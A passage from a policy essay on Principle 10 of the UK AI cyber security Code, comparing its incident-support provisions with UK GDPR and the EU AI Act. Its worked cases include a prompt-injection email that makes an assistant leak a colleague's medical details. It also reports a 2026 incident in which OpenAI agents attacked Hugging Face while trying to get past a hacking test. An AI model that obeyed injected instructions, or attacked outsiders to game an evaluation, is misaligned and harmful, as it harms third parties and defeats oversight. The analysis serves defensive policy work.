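A processor handles personal data on a controller's instructions. ETSI notes that an organisation's role in data protection law depends on its part in creating and setting up the AI system. That role can change with the use of the data. If the model company begins training its own models on the retailer's chats, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own. It then generally has to inform the people concerned itself, subject to some exceptions. Under the Code, the retailer still tells customers. This gives them one place to look, but the law puts the duty on the company that decided to use their data. The law also requires a binding contract between controller and processor, which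 gives the retailer more leverage over a supplier that withholds information than a voluntary code can.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls deployers "users", but a deployer under the Act is closer to the Code's System Operator than to its End-user. Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and cybersecurity, foreseeable circumstances that create risks, human oversight, and maintenance, including software updates. This list is far more specific than "all necessary information" in 10.2 of the Code.

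Article 13 does not require anyone to pass those instructions on to the public. Under Article 26, deployers that use certain high-risk systems in decisions about people must tell those people they are doing so, but need not explain the system's limitations. The Code therefore goes further than the Act on what the operator tells the user, although the Act is stronger on what the builder tells the operator.

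Article 13 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade body Leaseurope reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The stand-alone group includes systems used in recruitment, education and credit assessment.

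A shopping assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, so Article 13 would probably not help this retailer. Article 53 is more useful because, since August 2025, it has required providers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. However, it exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, so a retailer that uses an open-weight model may have no right to documentation under the Act.

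## Security incidents and people who never used the system

Provision 10.3 is the only part of Principle 10 that covers people who do not use the AI system. It recommends that Developers and System Operators help End-users and Affected entities to contain a cyber security incident and limit its effects, both during and after the incident. It also recommends that they document this process and agree it in their contracts with End-users.

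Both recommendations use "should", and neither has a deadline. The provision also doesn't explicitly say that anyone must tell users an incident has happened. Helping people usually involves telling them, because a customer who doesn't know about a leak can't watch for forged messages that exploit it. But an operator could shut the attacker out, reset every password and describe this as routine maintenance. Provision 10.2.2 would require the operator to explain the security update to End-users, but arguably not to mention that someone had already exploited the flaw.

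DSIT was stricter about internal preparation. Under 6.5, developers and operators "shall" create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. Under 12.1, operators "shall" log system and user actions, partly so that they can investigate incidents. An operator's incident management plan can still leave out the people whose data an intruder took.

### What changed from the draft

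Provision 10.2 of the UK government's May 2024 draft made Developers alone responsible for "proactively" supporting affected End-users and System Operators. In the final version, System Operators should also help, which makes sense because they usually have the customers' contact details. However, the final version doesn't divide the work, so a Developer and a System Operator could each wait for the other to act.

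The final version also removes operators from those who should receive help, which is harder to justify. If an attack hits the model company in the retailer example, the retailer needs to know what the attacker accessed before it can advise its own customers, but 10.3 no longer recommends that the model company support it.

DSIT also deleted the word "proactively", without explaining why. That word was the closest the provision came to a duty to notify, because a Developer can hardly offer people unprompted help without revealing that something is wrong. DSIT described the new provision as placing "obligations" on both Developers and operators, although it remained a recommendation.

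### The guide's advice on incidents

The Code doesn't define "support". Sotiropoulos recommends a documented process that covers containment, assessing the impact and recovery, and that specifies what the Developer and the operator will each do. It should also identify any AI specialists they may need, and people with disabilities should be able to use the help on offer. He then gives an example for each of his four scenarios:

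- A company with a chatbot helps End-users who report biased or inappropriate answers. Specialists in language models work out whether an update, a hostile input or a configuration mistake caused the problem, and the company publishes guidance.
- The supplier of a fraud detection system helps financial institutions to deal with a surge of wrong fraud alerts. Its experts use SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating which inputs drove a prediction, and advise on changing the alert threshold or rechecking transactions.
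- A provider of a large language model responds to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and to misuse such as deepfakes. It posts its analysis and recovery steps on a dedicated web page.
- The small organisation behind an openly available model draws on outside researchers and developers to help users after data poisoning or toxic output. It publishes updates through a wiki, mailing lists and forums.

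The advice on fraud alerts is the most practical, because a bank could act on it the same day. The chatbot process starts only when a user complains, so it is little use when data is stolen without users noticing. Some of the examples also go beyond attacks on AI systems, since someone can make a deepfake with a model that is working normally.

The guide gives little help with people who never used the system. Its only example of affected entities is the financial institutions, which appear to be customers of the fraud detection company. A shopper whose card stops working because of a false alert would be a much better example, but the guide contains nothing for that shopper. In the deepfake example, the experts assist "affected users", a term that doesn't necessarily include the person in the fake video.

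### Who is an Affected entity?

According to DSIT, some respondents to the consultation thought "end-user" was too narrow because it left out technology affected by AI, and consumers affected by the creation or use of an AI system. DSIT responded by creating a new group called Affected entities. It defines these as people who are "not directly affected" by an AI system or by a decision that relies on its output, and who do not have to interact with the system. The definition also includes technologies in the same position, for example an app or an autonomous system.

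Read literally, this definition of an Affected entity excludes the people who most need help, those directly harmed by a system they have never used. It also includes people whom no AI system has ever affected, but that is a less serious defect, because 10.3 is about limiting the effects of an incident and people who have suffered none need no support.

The Code's wording probably comes from a definition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Appendix A* describes "affected individuals/communities" as those "directly or indirectly affected by AI systems or decisions based on the output". Its next sentence, about people who do not necessarily interact with the system, is identical to the one in the Code. DSIT said it had aligned its definition of an End-user with NIST's, so it had very likely seen this one too. If so, it replaced "directly or indirectly" with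 "not directly", and groups, communities and organisations with "technologies", so a company is no longer clearly covered.

A more charitable reading is that DSIT meant "indirectly affected". Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier*, a legal briefing, paraphrases the definition as those "only indirectly affected". An even more generous reading is that DSIT saw use as the direct connection to a system, so that Affected entities are those who are affected by a system but don't use it. This reading best fits DSIT's reason for creating the group, but it is furthest from the definition's wording.

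The phrase is unlikely to be a misprint, since DSIT used it in the Code and the consultation response, and ETSI repeated it in its specification and its standard. But ETSI copied so much else unchanged that its repetition of the phrase is weak evidence of a deliberate choice.

### Three cases

Suppose an office worker's AI assistant can read his inbox. An attacker sends him an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards a folder of his emails to the attacker. One of them discusses the sick leave of a colleague who has never used the assistant.

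The leak of her medical details affects her directly in the ordinary sense, so the literal definition excludes her. She might qualify on Deloitte's reading, because the attack reached her through someone else's inbox. She clearly qualifies if the test is whether the system affected her without her using it. Useful support could be as simple as her employer telling her what the email said about her and whether the attacker had published it.

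If an attacker tampers with the model that a lender uses to score loan applicants, the lender may refuse someone who would otherwise have got a loan. The lender's staff use the model, while the applicant only fills in a form. The refusal is a decision based on the model's output and affects the applicant directly, so both the literal definition and Deloitte's paraphrase seem to exclude the applicant, and only the most generous reading would include them.

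This applicant probably depends on being told more than the woman in the email case does, because a refusal from a compromised model looks like any other refusal. The lender could use its logs to find everyone the model had scored since the attack, then score them again with a clean version. Provision 5.3.1 recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", which would give the lender that clean version. But restoring the model would not correct past decisions unless the lender also went back to them.

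In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to get past a test of hacking ability.

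Both the literal definition and Deloitte's paraphrase exclude Hugging Face because it was the target and so was directly affected. It is also a company, not an "individual", though its platform could count as a "technology". People who kept their models on the platform might qualify as indirectly affected, in which case 10.3 would, oddly, cover Hugging Face's customers but not Hugging Face itself.

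A better definition wouldn't settle this case, because the harm came from an AI rather than from an attack on one. The wording of 10.3 could cover it, since it refers to "a cyber security incident" without saying whose. But attacks by AI are outside the Code's scope, so it has no clear provision for an outside organisation that an AI system attacks. That organisation would still need much the same help from the system's operator: a technical contact, a record of what the agents did and confirmation that they had stopped.

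### A process agreed with other people

Even with a perfect definition, provision 10.3 would have a gap, because the support process is to be agreed in contracts with End-users, and Affected entities generally have no contract with the operator. The office worker's colleague, for example, can't negotiate the terms of his AI assistant and may not know it exists.

An operator could still include her. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets someone outside a contract enforce a term that benefits them, if the contract identifies them by name, class or description and doesn't show that the parties intended otherwise. A contract for the email assistant could promise support to "any person whose personal information an attacker obtains through the service". Few suppliers are likely to make such an open-ended promise to strangers, and 10.3 does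 not call for one. The operator could more easily publish the process, with a contact address for anyone who thinks an incident has affected them. It could go on the same page as the vulnerability disclosure policy that 6.4 requires.

Principle 10 also does not require organisations to tell affected entities anything before an incident. Its title mentions Affected Entities, but provisions 10.1 to 10.2.2 name only End-users. A lender could follow all of these provisions without telling applicants that it uses a model. An applicant might then learn of the model only if the lender disclosed that someone had tampered with it.

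### What the law gives them

Data protection law protects the people the data is about, whether or not they use the system or have signed a contract. Under Article 33 of the UK GDPR, a controller must report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of it where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high.

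Two other duties apply even without a security incident. Article 14 of the UK GDPR sets out what an organisation must tell people whose personal data it obtained from another source. Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems in decisions about people to tell those people.

| | Provision 10.3 | UK GDPR Article 34 | UK GDPR Article 14 | EU AI Act Article 26(11) |
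|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | End-users and Affected entities | People whose data is in the breach | People whose data came from elsewhere | People subject to certain high-risk systems |
| Trigger | A cyber security incident | A breach likely to cause them a high risk | Obtaining the data | Using the system in decisions about them |
| What they get | Support, which the Code doesn't define | The nature of the breach, likely consequences, measures taken and a contact | Purposes, recipients, rights and the source of the data, among other things | The fact that they are subject to the system |
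| Deadline | None | Without undue delay | A reasonable period, at most one month | None stated |
| Force | Recommendation | Law | Law | Law, from 2 December 2027 |

The law helps the office worker's colleague much more than the Code does. A leak of her medical details could well pose a high risk, in which case Article 34 requires her employer, as controller, to tell her. A public announcement can replace individual messages if those would take disproportionate effort. Article 14, which covers privacy notices, may help her less, because it has a similar exception and an employer could argue that it can't send a notice to everyone whose name appears in an email. The employer must then protect their interests in other ways, such as by publishing the privacy information.

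The loan applicant's position is less certain. A personal data breach means a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. If the attacker changed stored credit scores, that is a breach. If the attacker changed only the model, which then produced wrong scores from accurate data, the lender could argue that nobody had altered any existing personal data. The applicant could reply that the false score is itself personal data. If the lender's argument succeeded, Article 34 would not apply, and the recommendation in 10.3 would be more useful than usual.

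Article 14 would still require the lender to tell the applicant about data it had bought from a credit reference agency. Article 26(11) would require the lender to disclose its use of the scoring system, but only if the Act applied to it, and not before December 2027 because the rules on high-risk systems have been postponed. Neither article requires the lender to reveal that the model has been compromised.

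Articles 14 and 34 protect individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, has no rights under them, and OpenAI would not have to notify it under Article 34. If the agents reached the personal data of Hugging Face's users, any duty to notify those users under Article 34 would normally fall on Hugging Face as the controller.

### One notice: the Mixpanel breach

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) shows what users may be told after a breach. Mixpanel was an outside company that analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied a dataset from its systems. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, then gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day and said it was contacting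 the affected organisations, administrators and users directly.

The notice said the attacker might have taken names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and account or organisation numbers. It listed chats, passwords, payment details and API keys among the data that was safe. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the stolen data in convincing fake messages, and told readers to check that any message came from an official OpenAI domain. It recommended multi-factor authentication, but said nobody needed to change a password. It also said it had stopped using Mixpanel.

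This is good practical advice, and OpenAI gave it within a day of receiving the data. But users heard 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the theft, and they could have been receiving fake messages throughout that time. The notice doesn't give the date of Mixpanel's first warning, so OpenAI's share of the delay is unclear. Provision 10.3 would not have shortened the delay, because it sets no deadline and Mixpanel was neither the Developer nor the System Operator. The breach also didn't involve an attack on an AI system, though users needed a warning just as much.

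The first version of the notice also described the affected group too narrowly, mentioning only API users. On 19 December OpenAI added that the breach had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had submitted help requests or logged in to the API website. It said it had identified and notified all of them in the original round of messages. But for 23 days, a ChatGPT user who missed the message and checked the public page could have concluded that the breach did not affect them.

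OpenAI could warn the people affected relatively easily, because the stolen records belonged to its own users and included their email addresses. An employer whose email assistant leaked a folder would have to search the messages for people who had never dealt with the assistant's supplier. Some might appear only by first name, with no address, and the employer would have to identify them before warning them.
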